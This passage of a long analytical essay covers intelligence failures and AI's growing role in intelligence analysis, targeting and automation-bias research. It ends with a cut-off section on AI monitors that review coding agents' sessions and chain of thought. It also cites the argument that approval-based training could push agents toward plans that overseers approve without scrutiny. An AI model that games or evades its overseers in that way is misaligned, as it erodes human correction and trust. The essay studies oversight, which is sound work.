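Less than a year later, Israeli intelligence achieved one of its greatest successes. In September 2024, pagers and hand-held radios that Israel had filled with explosives blew up in the hands of Hezbollah members across Lebanon, and air strikes killed much of the movement's leadership. The operation needed engineers to build the devices and people to arrange for Hezbollah to buy them without becoming suspicious. The air strikes needed accurate, current information about where particular men were.

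This is good evidence that Israel's technical skill had not declined, and that it works well alongside human work when an agency has spent years on a target. It also fits the explanation that the October failure came from Israel's priorities, because Hezbollah was one of the targets that had drawn attention away from Hamas.

But the operations tested a different ability from the one that failed in 2023. They showed that Israel could locate commanders for the air force to kill, which it could also do in Gaza. Hanauer and Connell note that before the Hamas attack Israel had extensive information on the group's bases, tunnels and rocket sites, most of it useful for choosing targets. Warning requires judging what an enemy will decide to do. Israel chose when to act in Lebanon, so its success there is little evidence that Military Intelligence would now recognise an attack that someone else was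 preparing.

### Changes since the attack

The reforms published so far are mostly meant to help troops fight. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield*, reports that the IDF has doubled the number of intelligence officers in each battalion and given combat brigades their own specialists in human, signals, imagery and open-source intelligence. New forward centres supply troops with processed information, so commanders under fire don't have to sort through it themselves. The open-source specialists partly make up for the unit the IDF closed in 2021, but their job is to help their brigades fight, and they may not notice a change of mood in Gaza two years before a war.

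Officials say better equipment will not be enough and the directorate must learn humility and listen to junior soldiers, according to Israel National News' *The quiet revolution in Military Intelligence* (2026). This is the right lesson to draw from V and the observers, but also the hardest to check from outside. A more concrete rule would let a junior analyst send a dissenting assessment past her commander and require someone to answer it in writing. Israel had a procedure like this on paper before 2023, so the army would also have to find out why it did so little good.

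Neither account gives a cost for the reforms or a date by which the directorate expects to have enough people who know Arabic well. The American agencies' experience after 2001 suggests that training them will be slow, and recruiting sources in Gaza after a long and destructive war is likely to take longer.

Haliva and Sariel accepted responsibility, and Sariel resigned. In November 2025 the new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, ruled that several officers bore command responsibility, and the army has since released Amidror from service. The military inquiries could not judge the politicians who had set the priorities, and Netanyahu long opposed a state commission that could. On 25 November 2026 a newly elected parliament voted 65 to 50 for a bill to establish one (The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026)). This was a preliminary reading, and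 the bill must pass three more. It provides for a commission with five members and seven million shekels in funding, which would have a year to publish an interim report.

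## AI-written analysis and AI-assisted targeting in the United States

Before October 2023, some Israeli officers thought software could replace listeners who knew Arabic. American agencies are now going further and using AI to help write conclusions. In April 2026 the CIA announced that AI had produced an intelligence report for the first time, and that the agency would build AI "co-workers" into all its software for analysts within two years.

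In *AI and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as something leaders delegate. A president can't watch a missile base or sit in on a foreign cabinet meeting, so he hands both the sensing and the sense-making to an intelligence service. Satellites and listening devices took over much of the sensing decades ago, while analysts kept the sense-making.

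In 1973 the misleading output was silence, and in 1998 it was a pile of pictures that nobody had looked at. When a language model, the kind of AI that writes text, does some of the interpretation, its mistakes appear in fluent paragraphs. An analyst who receives the model's text has to decide how much of the source material to read herself. The model saves her little time if she reads all of it, but if she reads none, she is passing on the model's judgment as her own.

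### The CIA's first machine-written report

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, announced the report in a speech on 9 April. Accounts differ on how much of the work AI did. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* says only that the agency had used AI to generate a report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no humans were involved. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls the report "fully autonomous".

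Neither Government Executive nor Semafor says what the report was about, who read it or how it compared with an analyst's work. A summary of foreign newspapers and a judgment on whether China will invade Taiwan could both be called intelligence reports, but the second is much harder to get right. The announcement therefore shows that the CIA has tried this, but provides little evidence of how well it went.

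Ellis also said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, which according to The Decoder included data processing and translation. The planned co-workers will sort incoming material, flag trends, check drafts against the analytic standards adopted after the Iraq failure, and help draft key judgments. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he said. But key judgments are the main conclusions of an assessment, and often the only part a leader reads. An analyst can rewrite the machine's draft, but she starts from the conclusions it selected. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves.

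CIA director Ratcliffe said that summer that the agency couldn't wait for a risk-free approach because none exists. "We have to move fast," he said (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). That is reasonable if the agency promptly learns which reports were wrong. The CIA has apparently published no error rates for its AI tools, so outsiders can't tell whether it learns this promptly.

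### Automated maps and a label for commanders

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and makes maps for the armed forces, has given more figures. Most come from a speech that its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, gave to an industry audience (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*).

| Task | Before | With automation |
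|---|---|---|
| Making one map | about 2 months | 20 minutes |
| Making 7,500 maps of Latin America | 7½ years | about 7½ weeks |
| Requesting a satellite picture, in tests | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Staffing a cell that picks urgent targets | more than 2,000 people | 20 people |
| Preparing data on ports | | 90% less time |
| Processing shipping messages | | about 65% less time, 35% fewer data entry errors |

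The first two rows are consistent only if the old process worked on well over a hundred maps at once, which is plausible for a large agency. Nearly all of these figures measure speed or staffing. Only the last row covers accuracy, and it concerns data entry. Whitworth said an army corps's smaller targeting cell, which used AI, matched or exceeded the efficiency of a famous cell from the Iraq war, but he did not say how often either cell picked the wrong building.

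NGA's models also produce millions of detections a day, each a spot in an image where software has identified a possible object. If there were two million and a person needed 20 seconds to check each one, checking them all would take about 11,000 hours, or nearly 1,400 people working eight-hour shifts. People can therefore check only a small share of the detections, and the software largely determines which ones.

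Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that by June 2025 NGA was putting a notice reading "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) on products that no person had handled before release. The notice includes a grid showing whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product or both. Whitworth wanted commanders and the president to know when machines had done this work so that they could ask more questions. A similar notice could have helped David Elazar in 1973, when he wrongly believed that Israel's listening devices were on.

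However, Whitworth's description of the notice did not include an error rate. A commander who reads the notice learns that a machine interpreted the picture, but not how often the machine is wrong. NGA has begun accrediting models against its own standards and had accredited two by May 2025. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving its models' accuracy "to meet or exceed human" performance among the agency's successes, but this wording could describe either a goal or a result.

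Whitworth said that for targeting, warning and safe navigation, a model may need to be "humble enough to accept that a human needs to double check". In May 2026 his successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, promised a plan for turning NGA into an "AI first organization", according to Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026).

### The case for machine analysis

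The best argument for these uses of AI is the one Schlesinger made in 1971 and Jeremiah made in 1998, that the agencies collect far more than people can read. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, NGA was taking in 70,000 data points a second by 2023, or about six billion a day. Bredenkamp told Congress in *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* that the volume will more than triple. With AI, the agencies can spend money on interpretation instead of on more collection.

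Even a mediocre filter could help analysts a great deal. Another article in The Cipher Brief describes NSA software that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so that analysts can concentrate on a small share of millions of intercepts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a million intercepts matter and analysts can read 10,000. They would find about one of the 100 on average if they chose at random, but 90 if software chose the 10,000 and caught 90 percent of what matters.

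The ten calls that the software misses may share a feature that hides them, though, such as a code name. India's scientists reportedly called one of their test shafts "White House", and a filter looking for talk of shafts could discard every call that used that name. Analysts would have trouble noticing this, because the ten calls are among 990,000 that nobody reads. Someone sampling the discards at random would need to read about 99,000 to find one.

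Supporters also say AI can test many rival explanations against the evidence, which analysts are supposed to do but rarely have time for. No published test seems to show how well this works on real intelligence questions. Past cases suggest it would help when the decisive fact is already in the files. In 2002, a program comparing Iraq's aluminium tubes with every rocket in the government's files would probably have found the match that the Army's specialists missed. AI would have helped analysts of Iran much less in 1978, because nobody had talked to the protesters.

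Speed is easier to demonstrate, but it may be less useful than it sounds. The Cipher Brief points out that an analyst can get machine-made correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to agree or for someone to check the sources. Supporters reply that leaders won't wait. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that the agencies could become obsolete without radical change.

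The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* makes a different case. Its writers build AI-based analysis teams, and they want software to record every judgment when an analyst makes it, so that somebody can score it later. They leave the judgment itself to people, because a model's explanation of its reasoning may not be the real reason it reached its conclusion. They suggest the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability *p* that an analyst gave and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

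B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Keeping such a record would be an improvement, but scoring warnings is tricky. Betts's Foreign Office official denied every year from 1903 to 1950 that war was coming, and was wrong twice. If his denials meant zero percent, he scores 2/48, or about 0.042. Suppose a colleague gave a 50 percent chance of war before both world wars and in eight years of peace, and zero percent in the other years. She would score 0.052, which is worse, although she warned of both wars he missed. If she had said 20 percent in those ten years, which is how often war actually followed, she would have scored 0.033 and beaten him. The score rewards honest probabilities, but it gives missing a world war the same weight as missing a minor coup.

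The writers say that their methods make it possible to measure accuracy but do not by themselves improve it, and that they have not yet shown results over a long period.

### Why human sources may become more valuable

Better processing doesn't help if the information exists only in someone's head. Mulligan argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) that AI will make intelligence from human sources more important. He is a researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, and a former CIA case officer.

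His first reason is that as AI makes technical collection cheap, rivals will have it too, so it will give less of an advantage. Anyone can already pay a commercial satellite company to photograph a place in detail. He compares this with betting on horses, where bettors made fortunes with statistical models in the 1980s. All serious bettors now use such models, so a small edge again comes from instinct about a particular horse.

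His second reason is that AI can fake phone calls. Suppose a country makes ten fake calls for every real one that matters. An eavesdropper who picks one of these calls at random has a 1 in 11 chance of hearing the real one. A human source who knows which call was real can make the intercept useful again, even if he doesn't know what the callers said.

The third is secure communication. If AI makes electronic messages untrustworthy, a spy can still leave a note in an agreed hiding place or pass it to someone in the street.

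Mulligan concedes that AI will also help liars. An agent could give a model his colleagues' names, his office's structure and his own past reports, and have it invent plausible new secrets to sell. Curveball was able to fabricate his story without AI partly because he was a trained engineer. With AI, someone who knows much less could tell an equally detailed and technically plausible story.

AI might also catch such people. Mulligan cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy by analyzing their faces, though he expects it to do worse outside the laboratory. The difference could be large. Suppose 1,000 volunteers come to American embassies offering secrets and 100 are telling the truth.

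| Accuracy | Truthful people accepted | Liars accepted | Share of accepted people who are truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98 | 18 | 84% |
| 80% | 80 | 180 | 31% |

At 80 percent accuracy, the system also turns away 20 truthful people, and one of them could be another Jamal al-Fadl, the volunteer who explained al-Qaeda to the Americans in 1996. Mulligan suggests letting an AI handle first contact with volunteers. This seems risky until someone has tested the AI on real volunteers.

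He calls his article "normative, not positive", meaning that it covers what services ought to do and makes few claims about what they are doing. His argument about competition is sound economics, but he doesn't measure how much human sources contribute now. The argument is also about the value of one additional human source, and he accepts that services may have fewer of them. Cameras and face recognition are making secret meetings harder, as Ratcliffe told the Senate in 2025.

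### The Maven system and the school in Minab

Mistakes in targeting can kill people within hours. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it had too few people to watch its drone video and wanted software to screen the footage first. Breaking Defense reports that the project led to two sets of tools. NGA Maven finds objects in images and video, and the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built, combines many kinds of military data. By May 2025, NGA Maven had about 20,000 active users.

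The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Cipher Brief puts the total at roughly 13,000 targets in a 38-day air campaign, with AI combining targeting data as it arrived. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

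Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. These are different failures, and more than one may have occurred. Outdated intelligence could have misled people even if they used no AI. An ignored warning would mean that someone had the right information and someone else failed to act on it. Over-reliance on AI would mean that people skipped a check because they trusted the software. To tell these failures apart, investigators would need to know how old the information about the site was, whether the software showed how old it was, whether the software or a person first proposed the target, and what the people who approved it looked at.

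The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an interest in saying so, and its statement is hard to assess without the findings. But the critics have not shown that the software was at fault either.

Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Only the military has the records, and a company can't correct a fault in its model if it doesn't know how the military used it.

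A human decision is also less reassuring if the human has little time to make it. Nobody has published how many people checked targets in Iran, so any figure for the time they had is a guess. But at 1,000 targets a day, a cell of 2,000 people working 12-hour shifts could give each target 24 hours of work, while a cell of 20 could give it about 14 minutes. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets long before the war, which would have allowed more time for checking, but also more time for the information to go out of date.

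### How well people check a machine's work

Ellis, Whitworth and Amodei all offer human review as a safeguard. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) surveys 74 studies of AI in investigations that use public information. It found much more research on collecting and analysing material than on verifying it, reporting it and helping leaders decide. Methods for having human analysts evaluate the systems are also largely missing. As its main safeguard, the survey still recommends that analysts handle verification and reporting while AI collects and sorts material, even though verification and reporting are some of the least studied parts of the work.

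They found a similar gap on hallucination, when a model presents something false as fact. More than 20 of the studies call it a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system hallucinated. The rate was 4 percent, under favourable conditions that others cannot reproduce. Researchers had also tested AI agents only in conditions where nobody was trying to fool them. India and Hamas both worked hard to mislead the people watching them, so an intelligence agency can't assume such conditions.

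The type of test also affects the result. In one study GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 91 percent of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly, while 30 human experts averaged 72 percent. In another, models had to sort incoming material, research it and write a report as analysts do, and none did this well enough for analysts to accept. Newer models may pass both tests, but the contrast is a good reason to distrust exam scores as evidence of how well a model can write reports.

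The survey covers published research, so it can't show what agencies have tested in secret. Still, it matters a great deal how many mistakes reviewers catch. Suppose an analyst's own drafts are wrong 10 percent of the time and a colleague catches half the mistakes, so that 5 percent of reports go out wrong. An AI makes mistakes in only 6 percent of drafts, but they are so well written that the reviewer catches just a fifth of them. The share of wrong reports is then

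0.06 × 0.8 = 0.048

A 40 percent improvement in the drafts has hardly improved the reports. An agency could measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by inserting known errors into some drafts, which would cost little compared with building the software.

### Framing, agreement and the training of new analysts

A researcher at the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, warned in June 2026 of several effects that a count of errors would miss. She argues that AI influences an analyst's thinking before there is a conclusion to check, because it helps frame the problem and suggests the options. An analyst who had asked a model in the summer of 1978 how the Shah would restore order would probably have received a fluent answer to the wrong question. A model can also propose better questions, but only if someone asks it to.

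She also worries that AI will push analysts towards the most common interpretation. In a hypothetical case where three agencies each have a 20 percent chance of misjudging a question, and judge it independently, all three will be wrong only 0.8 percent of the time. If all three start from the same model's draft and change little, that figure could approach 20 percent. In 2002 the Department of Energy was right about the tubes when the CIA was wrong, and a shared first draft might have removed even that disagreement.

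But analysts often agreed on the wrong answer before they had AI. Several countries failed to foresee India's nuclear tests, and Israel's red teams mostly endorsed the prevailing view of Hamas a week before the attack. A fair study would compare AI's effect on agreement with how much analysts already copy one another, and apparently nobody has published one. She recommends using several models alongside human judgment, marking which parts of a report came from AI, and recording the prompts. Ellis also wants several suppliers, but his stated reason is that no single company should be able to constrain the CIA.

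Her third warning concerns junior analysts, who learn partly by writing a draft, defending it to someone more experienced and rewriting it. If a machine supplies a tidy draft, the senior analyst finds less to correct and the junior has fewer chances to learn why a judgment was weak. Her article includes no measurements of this effect, and most experiments on skill loss have involved other occupations. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and agencies that already struggled to replace experienced people should take it seriously.

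Whitworth's plans could add to the problem. He wants NGA's most experienced staff, some with more than 40 years' service, to act as "coaches and mentors" to its models. These staff would otherwise be coaching new analysts, and their time is limited. NGA would see its models improve within months, but it might not notice a shortage of good reviewers until the late 2030s, when the people it hires now should be ready to take over.

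## Experiments on whether people lose skill when AI does the work

The history of the intelligence agencies cannot show whether machines made their analysts less skilled. Budgets, priorities and enemies changed along with the technology, and nobody gave the same analysts the same test before and after. Researchers have recently begun testing doctors, programmers and students this way. They don't seem to have tested intelligence analysts yet, so the results apply to analysts only by analogy.

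AI can affect a person's work in at least three ways. People may do the job better or worse while the AI is helping. They may do it worse when they go back to working without it, which is skill loss in the strict sense. Beginners who always have AI may never learn the job. A hospital that counts only how many tumours its doctors find with AI could overlook skill loss and poor training for years.

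### Bainbridge's irony

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Engineers automate the parts they understand well, which are mostly the routine ones. The operator watches the machine and takes over when something goes wrong, so the work left to her is rare and difficult. Without the routine work as practice, her skills fade, and because she is no longer running the process herself, she knows less about its current state when she has to step in.

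Better automation makes this worse because it leaves people less practice. If an operator used to handle 1,000 cases a year, a machine that takes over 90 percent of them still leaves her 100 to practise on, but one that takes over 99 percent leaves her only ten, probably the hardest.

The best-established evidence that people lose skill when machines do the work comes from aviation, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). Automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Other researchers have found that manual flying suffers too. If thinking skills do fade first, intelligence agencies should worry more than airlines, because an analyst's job is almost entirely thinking.

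### Results while the AI is helping

Doctors can do considerably better with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. There were 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the other, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Two radiologists read every scan in the group without AI. In the AI group, software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them find suspicious areas.

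Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. It produced no more false alarms and took less of the radiologists' time. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it, but that difference could be due to chance.

These figures don't show how well the same radiologists would read scans if the software failed. Even a large loss of skill might be worth accepting, though. Suppose their unaided detection fell by a fifth, from 73.8 to 59 percent. A clinic whose AI worked on a share *a* of days would then detect

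80.5*a* + 59(1 − *a*) percent of cancers

which beats the old 73.8 percent as long as the AI works on more than about 69 percent of days. Hospital software should manage that easily. An intelligence agency can't rely on the same average, because an enemy who learns what the software misses can choose to attack in that way.

AI can also fail while switched on, by giving wrong advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested for it in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

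Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, some of it wrong, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, when the AI was wrong, cadets had about an 8 percent chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18 percent for the public.

Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing, and so had good reason to take advice. The difference remained after Kahn and her colleagues adjusted for practice scores, though they could not separate the effect of West Point's training from the kind of person who goes there.

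Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure is probably too high because it seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. It covers 516 cadet trials, which is almost the same as the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519).

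Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they read that testing was still going on. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. NGA's notice on machine-made products might therefore help commanders more if it included test results.

The experiment measured only how people respond to wrong advice, not whether they fail to act because a machine has raised no alarm, the mistake David Elazar made in 1973.

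Experts make these errors too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across an important threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in 38. A more accurate AI would have led to more corrections than new mistakes. Time pressure made such errors larger but not more common.

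Experts doing their own jobs are probably less prone to automation bias than the best-known experiments suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on realistic tasks. Three of the nine that found it did too, but their effects were much weaker.

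The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people failed in this way more often when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is another example of Bainbridge's irony, since people get the least practice at catching a machine's mistakes when it seldom makes them.

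### Colonoscopy after AI arrives

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

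The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 that the same doctors did without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 percent of the later ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians.

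All the doctors started using AI at about the same time, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was missing for 37 percent of patients. They also had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The largest falls came at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, which would also happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

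Critics have also objected that the drop in adenomas found per examination was not statistically significant. This objection is weak, because the number fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result, and the study was too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas found did not change, which is more reassuring.

On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, still a lower rate than before they had AI. The later patients may have been healthier, which would lower the rate on days with and without AI. Or the doctors may have lost skill, and the AI only partly made up for it. The Polish data can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers called the study "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to letters about it.

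A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres, so the detection rates in the two countries are not directly comparable.

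| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish doctors may have got into the habit of waiting for the software's marks, which could fade once the software is gone. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on.

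The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill. AI did not improve the experienced doctors' detection, so they may never have relied on it. The beginners did improve with AI, but by the last period they had been doing colonoscopies for well over a year longer, and the extra practice could hide a loss. Three of the seven beginners did fewer than 30 examinations in that period. The data make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely among the experienced doctors, but a smaller fall is possible.

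Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, suggest calling the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who trusts the software to spot growths might spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They think this shift is harmful only if a hospital lets its doctors lose the skills they need when the AI is absent or wrong. To find out whether this has happened, a hospital would have to measure its doctors' performance with AI and without it separately.

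### Learning a skill with AI

The colonoscopy studies mostly concern people who already had the skill, while *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested people who were still learning one. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks with a code library none of them had used, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, the AI users averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI users did not finish significantly faster, and they fell behind particularly in debugging, which people need to catch an AI's mistakes.

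Scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that programmers who asked it about concepts scored at least 65 percent, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. But the programmers chose how to use it, and the weaker or less interested ones may have been more likely to hand over the work. Anthropic, which sells such assistants, ran the experiment, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the result.

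*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar gap among 55 students. Immediately after writing a program, 85 percent of those who had worked alone could accurately recall a line of it, compared with 48 percent of those who had used AI. Forgetting a line that AI wrote is hardly a loss of skill, though. The students who worked alone also did better on the quiz as a whole, but they had spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, which may have helped them as much as working without AI.

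In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers gave 354 people a series of fraction problems and let 191 of them use AI, then took it away without warning for the last three problems. Those who had used AI solved fewer of these than the others and gave up more readily. Adults don't forget fractions in a few minutes, so the difference probably reflects less effort or less warming up. It could still matter to an organisation whose AI stops working in a crisis.

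Other experiments found no harm, or even a benefit. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people learned with or without an AI assistant and then took a test alone. Access to AI raised their scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. In a 2025 experiment with 117 people, ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that Karny and colleagues (2024) also found that AI helped people while they used it, with no loss or gain of skill afterwards.

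Older technologies also give some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But a calculator only does the arithmetic and leaves students to work out what to calculate, while a language model can do both.

In Contractor and Reyes's trial, as in Shen and Tamkin's, the people who asked for explanations learned most, while those who had the AI produce the text lost their gains when they no longer had it. This is probably the best clue to when AI helps learning, but testing it would require an experiment that randomly assigns some people an AI that only explains and others an AI that also does the work.

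Nearly all these experiments lasted between an hour and a few weeks, so they can't show what years of AI use would do to someone's career. But they give managers reason to be careful about judging trainees by work done with AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people were slower at logic puzzles without AI than their speed with it suggested. An intelligence agency could misjudge its junior analysts in the same way.

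### Supervising AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent plans, runs other software and edits files faster than anyone can follow, and occasionally asks a person for permission to continue. After dozens of harmless requests, the person starts approving them without looking. The person also does less of the underlying work, and so is less likely to recognise a bad request.

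AI models pose a danger that the industrial control systems of 1983 did not, because developers often train them on people's approval. If tired supervisors approve any plan that is confidently worded and easy to skim, training will produce more plans like that, and the next supervisor will find mistakes harder to spot.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility and have not measured it. Some of their evidence is programmers' own accounts of losing concentration. They also cite a study that recorded the brain activity of people writing essays with AI. That study had only 54 participants, and Margondai and colleagues note that other researchers have since criticised its analysis in print.

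They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people a page to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its supervisor has to follow many steps as they happen. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to supervise agents. The Norwegian doctors, at least, showed no measurable harm after more than a thousand examinations with AI.

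### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, including rotating staff between tasks and planting known errors to see whether supervisors notice, but test none of them. Few of these remedies have been tested directly on professionals.

Having people record their own judgment before they see the AI's is a popular way to try to keep its answer from influencing theirs, but it does not remove automation bias. The cadets and the pathology experts both did this, and some still abandoned right answers for wrong ones. It may well reduce the bias, but neither experiment tested this, because neither had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that making people think before they accept advice reduces over-reliance, and that users tend to like such systems less.

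Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. Doctors at the Polish centres already did something similar, though not by design: they performed 648 of 1,382 examinations without AI after the centres introduced it. If AI did cause the fall in detection, working unaided almost half the time was not enough to prevent it. Longer breaks might work better, and the Norwegian results are weak evidence for this. Practice sessions in which someone tells the doctors what they missed might also work better. Apparently nobody has randomly assigned professionals to such practice and compared their skills with those of colleagues who always had AI.

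*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that metacognitive feedback, which prompts people to notice how they are thinking, led them to hand less of their work to an AI assistant. Doing more of the work themselves should help them keep their skills, but only a test months later could confirm this.

An intelligence agency would find any of these remedies hard to evaluate, because real warnings are so rare. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a study needs about

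(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) / 0.06² ≈ 820

cases in each period. A colonoscopist finds an adenoma in roughly every fourth patient, whereas a warning analyst may see one surprise attack in a career. The agency would have to use old cases with known outcomes, disguise them so that analysts didn't recognise them, and have analysts judge some with AI and some without, year after year. If each analyst spent one day a month on this, it would take about 5 percent of her working time.

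## Using AI to monitor AI systems

An intelligence agency may go decades between surprise attacks, but a company running AI agents can collect hundreds of cases of odd behaviour in a few months. Nobody can read everything the agents do, so developers use AI monitors, which are AI systems that review what other AI systems do and flag what looks wrong. People mostly read what the monitors flag. The CIA had a similar problem with satellite photographs, except that an AI monitor also takes over much of the interpretation from people.

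### How OpenAI watches its agents

In March 2026, OpenAI disclosed how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), an AI monitor reads a record of each session after it ends. The record includes the tools the agent used and its chain of thought (the notes in which a model works through a problem before acting). The monitor looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's wishes or the company's security rules, and sends suspicious cases to people.

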